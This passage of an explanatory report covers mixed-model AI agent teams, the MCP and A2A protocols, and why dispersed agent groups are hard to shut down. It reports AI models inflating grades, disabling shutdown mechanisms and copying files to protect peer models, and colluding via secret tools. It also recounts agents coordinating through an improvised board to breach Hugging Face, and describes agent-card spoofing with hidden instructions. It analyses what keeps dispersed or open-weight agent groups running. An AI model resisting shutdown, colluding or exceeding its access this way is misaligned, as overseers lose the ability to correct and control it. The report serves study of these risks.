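| Restaurant spending per person | 13.0 | 6.1 | 29.5 | 6.0 |
| Petrol used in a car's lifetime | 38.5 | 13.1 | 85.8 | 41.7 |
| Blood donations per day | 9.4 | 1.1 | 54.8 | 15.8 |
| Google's share price | 15.0 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 |
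| Amazon's share price | 15.9 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 15.0 |
| Disney+ subscribers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The pool did best on only three of the eight questions, and on restaurant spending it beat Gemini by less than a tenth of a point. Brenne and Meske report the largest improvement, 37 percentage points, on the subway question, where a typical single answer in the pool was off by 110% and the pool's average by 72%. Claude's average was off by only 41%. Someone who knew which model was best on each question would usually have done better using that model alone. Without that knowledge, the pool is a reasonable choice, since its error was below the mean of the three models' errors on seven questions.

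Averaging two models' guesses can give a closer answer than either guess only if one is too high and the other too low. For example, if the true answer is 100 and the models guess 120 and 90, the average is 105, which is closer than either guess. If the second model instead guesses 110, its error is the same size, but the average is 115, which is further from the true answer than the second model's guess.

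Restaurant spending was like the first case. GPT-5's median answer was $3,250 and Claude's was $2,100, on either side of the true $2,796. On the two share prices, all three models' medians were too low, and so was the pool's. The pool still came first there, but mixing may not be the reason. The individual answers in the pooled set were more accurate, on average, than those in any of the one-model sets. The average accuracy of a mixture of the same three models should fall between that of the best and the worst, so this was probably luck.

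The pool was better at indicating uncertainty. Each model also gave a 90% confidence range for each answer. The averaged range contained the true value on all eight questions for the pool and on five or six for each model alone.

Shared mistakes matter in the same way when one agent checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a standard formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

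P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The study measured ρ for 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

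Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.36, as in one model family, 4.2% of errors get past both, compared with 3.3% at the 0.26 correlation between families. Two reviewers from the same family would also let 3.3% through if each missed only 8%, so a modest gain in accuracy helps as much as switching one reviewer to another family. In the measured data, both members accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With the other type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

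Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of φ, is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one set of sentences and beat it on the other two. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so on ambiguous sentences some of the shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings.

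Mixing model families raises the limit on how many independent agents a team is worth, however large the team. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated this limit from debates among 3 to 30 agents. It was 1.2 to 1.7 for teams on one model and 1.8 to 2.9 for teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral. Mixing therefore raised the limit by roughly half to one independent agent.

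A team could gain more if it could tell which of its members was right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a mixture of questions to 15 models from nine developers. The best model got 92.3% right, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen also tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, but they closed almost none of this gap. One of them, GPT-5-mini, sent every question to the same model. Software teams may have an advantage because they can often run tests to see which answer works.

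Who developed two models is only a rough guide to whether they make different mistakes. In Chen's data, the correlation between models' mistakes was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) measured candidate models' mistakes directly, and teams chosen this way did better than teams chosen only for their members' individual quality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more mistakes, so the benefit of mixing models may shrink as they improve.

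### Mixed teams on longer work

Unlike averaging, most of the work that companies give to teams needs cooperation. Tessera and colleagues' game puts three agents in a world where they gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks need two or three agents to act in the same turn, and others need one agent to finish what another has started. When agents running on Gemini could not communicate, their coordination score fell from 17.5% of the maximum to 5.3%.

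The researchers compared the scores of six mixed teams with the average score of the same three models when each played alongside two copies of itself. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Mixed team | Solo tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma | +1.1 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma | +2.0 | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen | +0.5 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
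| GPT-5.4, Gemma, Qwen | +1.8 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemini as warrior, two Gemmas | −0.1 | −6.9 | −3.0 |
| Gemini as miner, two Gemmas | +1.0 | −3.3 | −0.8 |

Every mixed team coordinated worse, and Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may have had trouble aligning their conventions and plans. However, the three mixed teams made up entirely of Google's models lost 3.8 points on average, while the three that combined models from different companies lost 2.7. Unequal ability could explain much of the pattern. A solo achievement counts for the whole team, so one strong agent can raise that score by itself, whereas a joint action fails if any agent it needs is late. Most teams had only ten runs, so the difference between the two groups may be chance, but the results give no sign that combining models from different companies does extra harm.

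*AgentFugue* (2026) found a clearer benefit from mixing models. Its agents researched difficult questions on the web and shared notes through a common hub. Adding a different model improved results faster than adding another copy of the same one, and the weaker models gained most. Agents in mixed teams also used one another's notes several times as much as agents in same-model teams did. NTT Research, the laboratory behind the flag game, also found that mixed teams did better, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), which gives no figures. Mixing probably helped in the research task but hurt in the survival game because research agents can use each other's notes at any time, while two agents in the game must often act in the same turn.

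Discussion among equals is a poor way to use a team of models from different companies. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI and Anthropic models of different strengths discussed exam-style questions for four rounds and then voted. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. Telling them which member had the most expertise on a question didn't close the gap, because they tended to compromise with the expert instead of deferring to it. Compromising also meant that a member told to sabotage the team did little damage. Teams built on a single model had the same weakness in a related test, so mixing models didn't cause it. A mixed team may do better with fixed jobs, such as a planner from one company and workers from another.

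### Whether a mixed group would pursue an aim of its own

Price-fixing experiments come closest to testing whether models from different companies can work together. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier study in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an enforcement mechanism did. Economic theory would predict similar levels of collusion, since whether high prices are profitable doesn't depend on who trained the sellers. This collusion doesn't show that the agents have formed an aim of their own, because a seller told to maximise profit is still working for its user, even if it uses a forbidden method.

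In other experiments, researchers offer agents a chance to collude and count how many accept. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open-weight models always accepted a secret tool that gave them an unfair advantage. They also always accepted harmless tools, so they may take whatever the experimenter offers. Claude always refused when the offer contained warning signs, such as the word "unfair". It still refused when the researchers removed any one of these signs, but always accepted when they removed all of them. A test with obvious warning signs could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

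*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative group a secret channel without suggesting that they collude. Some of the 19 models tested seemed to collude anyway, and larger models' actions tended to be less collusive. There were too few runs to establish that any particular model colluded.

Protecting another agent from shutdown, against instructions, would be better evidence that an agent has an aim no user set. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each tested model had to grade another AI model or manage its files, and doing the job properly would get the other model shut down. The tested model learned from company records or its own memory how well the two had worked together. Nobody asked the tested models to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did, for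 instance by inflating a grade, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model's files to safety. They did so more often for a model that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%.

The models may have been role-playing. The setting was a fictional company, and a record of a trusted partner just before a decision about the partner's shutdown could suggest a story in which the model is supposed to save its friend. Potter and colleagues list role-playing and imitation of training data among the possible causes. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier findings about self-protection largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, replies that its prompts had no such language. That answers the objection about prompts, but the trust record could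 still have cued the models to role-play. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the other model's files even when it ran in software that companies use for real work, which counts against pure role-play.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed that models protect cooperative partners more, but it did not confirm the original study's figures for how often they do so. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different figures when it ran that model again. More reasoning made Gemini protect its partner more often, but had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2.

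The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had the AI. This makes special loyalty to other AIs an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to harm a colleague is more likely, but it would still be a problem in a company where agents grade each other. Both studies varied how cooperative the partner had been but not who had made it, so they don't show whether a model would treat a competitor's model differently.

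### What would settle the question

The July incident can't settle the question either, because it shows cooperation only among OpenAI's models. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on one of those models and the rest on another. An agent from another company, without OpenAI's training in collaboration, might have ignored the board, joined it or reported it.

Researchers could test whether models from different companies can work together by recreating the July conditions in a sealed environment. They could give agents separate tasks, some of them impossible, and leave a way for the agents to find one another. Some groups would run entirely on one company's model, some on another's, and some on a mixture. In half of the mixed groups, the agents would know which company had made each of the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence that models forming networks prefer to link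 to models like themselves, so agents with this information might split up by company.

The researchers would then measure how often agents joined a forbidden project and how often they helped agents with different tasks. Some projects should be of no use to the agents' own tasks. If mixed groups joined only the useful projects, each agent might just be pursuing its own user's goal by improper means. If they also joined useless ones when no prompt encouraged teamwork, that would be evidence of a shared aim.

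The experiment would need many separate groups. Agents on one board influence each other, so a single board with 1,000 agents is closer to one observation than to 1,000. It would also need several models from each company, because the versions of Claude in *SWE-Team-Bench* behaved so differently from one another. For the shutdown studies, it would be enough to vary which company made the partner while keeping the partner's record the same.

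## How agents connect across cloud platforms

An agent that hires another on a different cloud needs the other's address, a credential that the other side accepts, and someone's permission to spend the money, even if the two agents already understand each other's text. Agent protocols now standardise much of how agents find and message each other, but companies still have to work out for themselves how permission passes from one agent to the next.

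### One agent spread over five companies

Suppose a manager at a hotel company asks the company's purchasing agent to buy 500 desk lamps for no more than $20,000. The manager deals with one agent, but five outside companies run its parts. The control program, which sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses, runs on one cloud platform. The hotel company keeps its contracts and price lists on another.

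| Part | Who runs it | What that company normally sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Text going into and out of the model, including tool results | Whether the model answers, and how fast |
| Control program | First cloud platform | Running time, network traffic and the bill | The machine and the account |
| Files | Second cloud platform | Which account opened or changed each file | Access to the files |
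| Stock-checking tool | Software company | Each request and the credential that came with it | What the tool returns |
| Payment | Payment company | The amount, the payee and the approval | Whether the money moves |

A cloud platform could often read more if it inspected a customer's machine or files, though contracts and encryption limit that. The hotel company sees the most, because it owns the control program and can log everything that passes through it. The payment company sees a charge but not the reasoning that led to it. The model provider sees the model choose a supplier, but learns whether the payment went through only if the control program sends the result back to the model. If the hotel company ran an open-weight model on its own cloud account, there would be no separate model provider to read the prompts.

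### The two protocols and who governs them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. A lamp supplier's agent might receive an order from a purchasing agent over A2A, then check its warehouse stock over MCP. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The purchasing agent sees only a description of the supplier's agent and the progress of the task, not the supplier's model, tools, memory or plan.

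Before A2A, agents built on different frameworks needed custom code for each new pairing, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). A shared protocol reduces this work because each framework needs only one connection to it. Linking ten frameworks therefore takes ten A2A connections instead of custom code for 45 pairs.

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which started in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and a rival IBM protocol merged into A2A that August. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. By October the foundation had 305 member organisations, including the US standards agency NIST, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

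The Agentic AI Foundation argues in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) that direct competitors will share a standard only if none of them controls it. Axios adds in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that housing the protocols together could make it easier for companies to switch between AI providers. But neutral governance covers only the standard, and each cloud company still sets the terms of its own service. For example, anyone using Google's hosted A2A service needs one of two permissions that Google defines, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

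MCP's current version dates from July 28, 2026. In the previous version, an agent opened a session with a tool's server, and its later requests had to go to the same machine or to one that shared its session records. Now every request includes the details the server needs, so any of the server's machines can answer it. A tool that needs to keep data between requests gives the model a reference to that data. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a shopping tool creates a basket and returns its number, and the model includes that number whenever it adds an item.

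### From finding a supplier to receiving the order

With the current version of A2A, the lamp purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's agent card, a file that lists the agent's skills, address and login requirements. A2A gives the card a fixed location on the supplier's website. The agent can also use a catalogue or an address that someone has entered in advance.
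2. The purchasing agent checks the website's security certificate, which shows that it has reached the supplier's domain. If the card has a digital signature, the agent can also confirm that nobody has altered the card.
3. The purchasing agent logs in with a credential that the hotel company obtained outside A2A. The supplier's agent must check this credential on every request.
4. The purchasing agent sends a message describing the lamps. The supplier's agent opens a task and gives it an ID. It can reject the task, or pause it to ask for something missing, such as a delivery address.
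5. While the supplier's agent works, the purchasing agent can ask for the task's status, keep a connection open for updates, or provide a web address where the supplier's agent can send them.
6. The supplier's agent returns the result, such as an order confirmation, and marks the task as completed.

A2A standardises the stages of a task, but the agents still bargain over price and delivery in ordinary text. Finding a supplier also takes some guesswork. Ghumare notes that there is no standard registry of agents. An agent's card describes each skill only in text such as a name, tags and examples, so a model or a custom list is needed to work out whether a supplier that offers "lighting procurement" sells desk lamps.

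An attacker can copy a trusted supplier's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the description, which the purchasing agent's model will read. Checking the card's signature would reveal the changed address, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing optional and only recommends that clients check signatures. A dishonest supplier can also sign its own card, so the hotel company still has to decide whether to trust the publisher that the signature identifies.

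### Where the manager's permission can get lost

Identity means which agent is making a request and whose agent it is, while authority means who allowed the request. For example, a supplier may be certain that an order for 500 lamps came from a hotel company's agent without knowing whether anyone at the company approved it.

The software company DSR Corporation argues in *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) that agents have no standard way to prove their identity, qualifications or authority. The claim is nearly right about authority, as the lamp purchase shows, but overstated about identity, since the supplier can sign its card and the purchasing agent has to log in.

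| Step | How the permission passes on | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The manager instructs the purchasing agent | A prompt and a company credential | The credential may allow any purchase, so that only the prompt contains the $20,000 limit |
| The agent checks the hotel's stock through a tool | A credential that works only for that tool | The tool may use its own account to get data from another service |
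| The agent hires the supplier's agent | A credential for the hotel company and a written message | The supplier's software can check the credential but not the limit in the message |
| The supplier's agent asks for a deposit | A request for approval that goes back to the manager | The approval may have no amount, expiry date or way to withdraw it |
| The hotel company pays | A payment approval outside A2A | The payment company may not know which task the approval was for |

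The first loss happens before the agent leaves the hotel company's own systems. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that offers its own identity system for agents, distinguishes standing authority from task-bound authority. Standing authority covers whatever an agent may do on any job. A company can already enforce it, for example by requiring a person to approve every use of a payment tool. Task-bound authority would cover only the lamp order and end with it, but neither protocol has a standard for this.

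At the second step, the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) allow a tool's server to accept only credentials issued for that server and forbid it to pass on any others. This prevents a stock-checking tool from using the manager's credential to open the company's accounts. But the tool may have a good reason to query a warehouse system on the manager's behalf, and MCP doesn't specify how the tool should show that the manager allowed this. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, reports that companies are improvising. One easy workaround is for the tool to use its own account, but that account may have access to data the manager isn't allowed to see.

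The hand-off to the supplier has a different problem, because A2A messages have no field for the action the sender wants. The supplier's agent has to infer it from the text. Security software can check a named action against a list, but it can't reliably check a written request for lamps. AGNTCY proposes an optional label that the purchasing agent would use to declare the action in advance. The label could only narrow what the agent was already allowed to do, because otherwise an agent could give itself new powers by declaring them.

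Suppose the supplier's agent now requires a non-refundable deposit of $4,000. A2A lets it pause the task and request authorisation. The purchasing agent can pass the request to the manager. If the purchasing agent were working for another agent, it could pause its own task and pass the request up, and so on until the request reached a person. The A2A Protocol specification recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because otherwise every agent along the chain might be able to read it.

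This lets a request for permission reach the manager, but A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, an agent must not assume that approval for one step extends to later messages about the same task. However, the supplier's software or the company that issues the credential may define approvals more broadly. The manager could therefore approve a deposit, and the supplier could treat that as permission to charge the balance too.

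To address this, AGNTCY proposes a credential that specifies who gave approval, the agents involved, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. For the lamps, it could allow a single $4,000 charge. AGNTCY has published an example but doesn't issue such credentials yet. It also cites the July incident as evidence that they are needed, though they would probably have helped only in part. Narrow permissions might have made the Hugging Face credentials useless to the agents that found them. But the agents also exploited software flaws, which an attacker can often do without a valid permission.

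### Adoption and reliability

Most of the adoption figures come from organisations that promote the protocols. When the new version of MCP came out in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software libraries for building with it. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million and said it had quadrupled that year. Downloads greatly exceed users, since automated systems may download the same library every time they rebuild a program. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, provides a better sign of use. It reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, but this is one company's figure, from a statement supporting the release.

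The main figure for A2A is the number of organisations that support it, though supporting a standard can mean much less than running a business on it. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put the number at more than 150 in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August.

The technical support is easier to confirm, because the cloud companies document it. In April, Microsoft (2026) published instructions for hosting an agent that any A2A client can call, whatever framework the client uses. Google and Amazon also host A2A agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation names Huawei as a user too. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to phone assistants in the same way. These are large consumer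 platforms, but connecting an assistant to an app on the same phone is easier than connecting two companies' agents on different clouds.

The foundation's announcement doesn't report how many tasks agents complete over A2A or how often they fail. Dependence on several companies does make interruptions more likely. If each of the five companies behind the purchasing agent is available 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, all five are available together

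0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

of the time. The agent would then be unable to complete a purchase for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, even before any failure on the supplier's side.

The security company Obsidian Security tested 660 login servers and found that only 4% let a new program register itself automatically, according to AuthZed, which sells permission software. MCP's July version phases out this kind of registration. Agents should instead publish their details at a web address that the login server can read. This should reduce paperwork between companies whose login servers support it, but it only identifies the connecting program and does not authorize it to buy anything.

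### What slows the agents down

Permissions are probably the biggest source of delay in setting up a new connection. AGNTCY explains that without automatic registration, someone has to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and keep it up to date. A company with 20 agents and 30 suppliers would have 600 registrations to maintain.

Long tasks can cause trouble once the agents are connected. According to Ghumare, an A2A request waits by default until the task finishes or needs input. That suits a quick question, but if the supplier needs 20 minutes to plan a delivery, a system between the two agents may close the connection before the plan is ready. The purchasing agent can instead ask for an immediate reply and check on the task later. Checking every five seconds for 20 minutes takes 240 requests, while a supplier that sends updates might need to send only four. But updates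 can't reach an agent behind a firewall that blocks incoming messages, so some agents have to keep checking.

This checking can run into rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Checking 500 open tasks every five seconds takes 100 requests a second. The model provider, the tool companies and the supplier may each set a different limit, and the lowest one can hold up the whole purchase.

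Agents can also fail to connect because they use different versions of the protocol. If the purchasing agent leaves out the version number, A2A treats its request as version 0.3, and a supplier that supports only version 1.0 will reject it. The official JavaScript library for version 1.0 came out four months after the specification, so companies that depended on it couldn't all upgrade right away.

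Working across companies also raises costs. Each side pays for its own model, so when a message is unclear, both pay for another round of reading and writing. MCP's July version lets agents store a tool server's list of tools for a set time so they don't have to fetch it again. The list also now comes in a fixed order, because model providers often charge less when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one.

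Agents can miss context or lose it later. The hotel company's files may contain a note that guests found the last lamps too bright, but the supplier's agent won't learn this unless the purchasing agent puts it in a message. The purchasing agent can later request the task's message history, but the supplier may return only part of it. Ghumare warns that A2A's sample software keeps tasks in temporary memory, so a restart can erase them unless the developer adds a database. Similarly, an agent using MCP can no longer find its basket if it drops the basket number when shortening its notes.

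Agents can also cooperate without either protocol. Ordinary web services can act as shared storage for agents on different clouds, much as a software store did for OpenAI's agents in July. Such cooperation wouldn't appear in the adoption figures.

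## Why a dispersed group of agents is hard to shut down

A group of agents spread over several companies can't be shut down from one place. The hotel company's purchasing agent relied on five outside companies, and each could stop only its own part. To stop a whole group, someone has to work out what keeps it running, who controls each of those things and whether the group could start again afterwards. Some groups are much harder to stop than others. A provider can cut off agents that use a model it hosts, but nobody can withdraw a model the operator has already downloaded.

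### Five things to stop

An agent stops acting when its program stops running, but the group may resume later if it keeps its credentials, instructions, money and access to a model.

| What to stop | Who can stop it | What they must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | The cloud platform, or whoever owns the machine | Which machines and accounts the agents use |
| Access to the model | The model provider, or whoever runs the servers for an open-weight model | Which accounts send the group's requests |
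| Credentials | The company that issued each one | Which credentials the agents hold |
| Stored instructions | The service that keeps the files, schedules or shared board | Where the instructions are, including any copies |
| Funds | The bank or payment company, or the customer whose account pays | Which accounts pay for the group's computers and models |

As in the lamp purchase, each of these parties usually sees only its own part. They may have to compare records before any of them can act, and a company may hesitate to share a customer's records on suspicion alone.

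Stored instructions are easy to overlook because they do nothing until a program reads them. Some systems also restart agents on purpose, as Carlini's compiler project did. This saves work after a crash, but the system can treat a deliberate stop as another crash. If an operator stops the agents but forgets to stop the program that restarts them, the same agents may soon be running again.

Some companies now sell tools for stopping agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, made by MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Such a tool should suit the hotel company's own purchasing agent. It would probably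 help less with a group that nobody set up, because the operator first has to know which agents and credentials belong to the group.

### Twenty hosts or one provider

Suppose a group runs on 20 hosts owned by different companies, and each host has a 95% chance of closing its part when asked. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 close is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Suppose a group of agents runs on 20 hosts, and each host independently has a 95% chance of closing when someone tries to shut the group down. On average 19 hosts would close, but nearly two attempts in three would leave at least one open. For a 90% chance of closing all 20, the chance of closing each host would have to be about 99.5%.

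Asking again helps if the failures were accidents, such as an email that nobody read. After two attempts, each host has a 0.25% chance of still being open, and the chance that all 20 have closed rises to 95%. A second request helps much less if the owner refused the first one or is waiting for a court order.

If all the agents use one company's model, the provider can stop them without help from any host. At the same 95% reliability, the chance of stopping the whole group is 95% instead of 36%. If the agents can use either of two providers, both have to act, and the chance falls to about 90%. The difficulty therefore depends much more on how many parties must act than on how many agents there are. Ten thousand agents that depend on one provider could be easier to stop than 20 agents that each run their own model on a separate machine.

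A single open host isn't always a problem, because an agent left without a working credential, money or a model can do very little. An agent that has all three might be able to restart the others.

### Restarts against removals

If agents or the programs around them can start new agents, stopping the group becomes a race. Let each running agent lead to b new ones per hour, and let the people trying to stop the group remove agents at a rate of d per agent per hour. A group that begins with n₀ agents then has, after t hours,

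n(t) = n₀ × e^((b − d)t).

Suppose a group starts with 100 agents and b is 0.10. If d is 0.15, about 30 agents remain after a day and about one after four days. If d is 0.05, the group grows to about 330 after a day. Real growth would slow once the group ran short of computers or money, but the equation does not include those limits.

The result depends on how many replacements an average agent starts before someone stops it. When d is 0.15, an agent lasts about 6.7 hours and starts 0.67 replacements, so the group shrinks. When d is 0.05, an agent lasts 20 hours and starts two, so the group grows. The people trying to stop the group can shrink it by finding agents faster or by making new agents harder to start.

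Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest several measures that would make new agents harder to start. Cloud platforms, online financial services and freelance job sites could check their customers' identities more strictly. This would slow a group down even before anyone located its agents, although honest customers would face the same checks.

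In July 2026, OpenAI's own staff supplied many of the new agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, staff launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these agents then joined the board. OpenAI could have ended this supply by not launching more, but it didn't yet know what the agents were joining.

### The case that a few companies hold the switch

A dispersed group of agents may not be very hard to shut down, because the most capable models run on scarce, expensive chips in large data centres, and a few companies decide who may use them. If the company providing a group's model withdraws access, the group's programs may keep running, but they will have no model to choose their next action.

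Both a company and a government have used this kind of control, and each needed only a decision about one company's models. After the July incident, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its research model, so agents could no longer run on it (Fortune, 2026). A month before the incident, US Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, 2026).

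Barnett and colleagues also think it is technically fairly simple to shut down AI that runs only in data centres. Governments could add a further control to the chips themselves. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against tampering, and countries would have to agree to build them into all the most advanced AI chips.

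The objection is right about the technical step, but it leaves out the time people need to recognise a problem and decide to act. The July agents were about as easy to stop as any group could be, because they all ran on OpenAI's models in an evaluation that OpenAI had launched. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI paused some evaluations after the outage in early July and then resumed them. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19, 22 days after the alert.

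OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to happen without a human decision. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier alert alone might not have been enough, since staff had received one in June and let the evaluation continue. The 30-minute rule addresses this more directly, because responders who are unsure are now expected to pause the activity.

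A group that used several providers would be harder to stop even with such a rule. Each provider would see only its own share of the requests, which might look harmless, and the group could carry on if even one provider failed to act.

### What came back in July and what didn't

OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board, and its security team also blocked a known route to administrator access and removed exposed credentials. Agents were communicating again about two days after the wipe.

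The wipe had no lasting effect because it didn't change what had led agents to communicate. New agents with impossible tasks could still write to a shared store and work out for themselves that they could use it to communicate. Deleting a shared board can destroy useful notes and slow a group down, but other agents in the same position may soon build another.

Activity fell much further after many agents stopped at once on July 12, and the intrusion ended after Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access the next day. The agents had been working partly from a customer's machine on the cloud platform Modal, so Hugging Face also had to contact Modal to have them locked out there.

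According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and recommended that users change theirs. This takes a lot of work but is sensible, because a company that can't be sure which credentials an intruder copied has to replace all those it might have copied.

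Stopping agents and revoking access therefore seem to have worked better than wiping the board, although the agents also had less reason to continue by then. The stop on July 12 left the agents' files in place, and those files later helped other agents regain administrator access to OpenAI's store.

### Models that anyone can download

The argument that a few companies can shut agents down is much weaker for open-weight models. A developer can remove the download from its website, but it can't delete the copies that other people already have or stop those copies from running.

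In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. If the gap stays the same, a provider controls any given level of ability for only about three months before people can download a model that matches it. After the July incident, OpenAI warned that other companies' models, "including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities".

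The estimate comes from benchmark scores, which measure ability, so an open-weight model with the same scores might be less persistent and collaborative than the July agents. But its users could train it further, and no provider would be monitoring what they did with it.

Agents that use an open-weight model still need computers to run it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte data-centre chips has 1,128 gigabytes, while a powerful graphics card for a home computer has about 32. One server can handle requests from many agents at once, so a group doesn't need one for each agent.

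The two large projects from earlier in 2026 give an idea of the scale. The table treats all of each project's tokens as output and assumes, for illustration only, that each server writes 5,000 tokens per second and that a chip costs $3 an hour to rent.

| Project | Tokens per second | Servers | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's DNA search (949 sessions, 21.5 hours) | 2,800 | 1 | $24 |
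| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work (10,000 agents, 88 hours) | 410,000 | 82 | $1,968 |

A group the size of the DNA search might therefore fit on one server, which almost any company could rent. The larger group would need 656 chips on 82 servers, which would cost almost $2,000 an hour. A cloud platform would be billing a customer for those servers and could shut them all off together if it knew what they were doing. But many legitimate companies rent that many chips, so the size of the order wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

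Barnett and colleagues suggest that investigators could sometimes trace rogue agents through their internet addresses. At best, the agents would be in a few data centres that are easy to find, but at worst, many copies would be running on personal computers, and it is unclear whether anyone could shut them all down. For now, a model with a trillion parameters is too big for an ordinary personal computer, so agents there would have to use smaller and usually weaker models. This limit will matter less as small models improve.

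Preventive measures would have to be in place before a model is released. Barnett and colleagues list options such as limiting the publication of models with dangerous abilities, which they consider technically ready, and making models that run only on particular hardware, which they do not consider ready. Limits on publication would keep useful models from researchers and companies that want to run their own, and would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

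### Measures against agents that have spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if agents had already spread around the world. Vermeer concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable.

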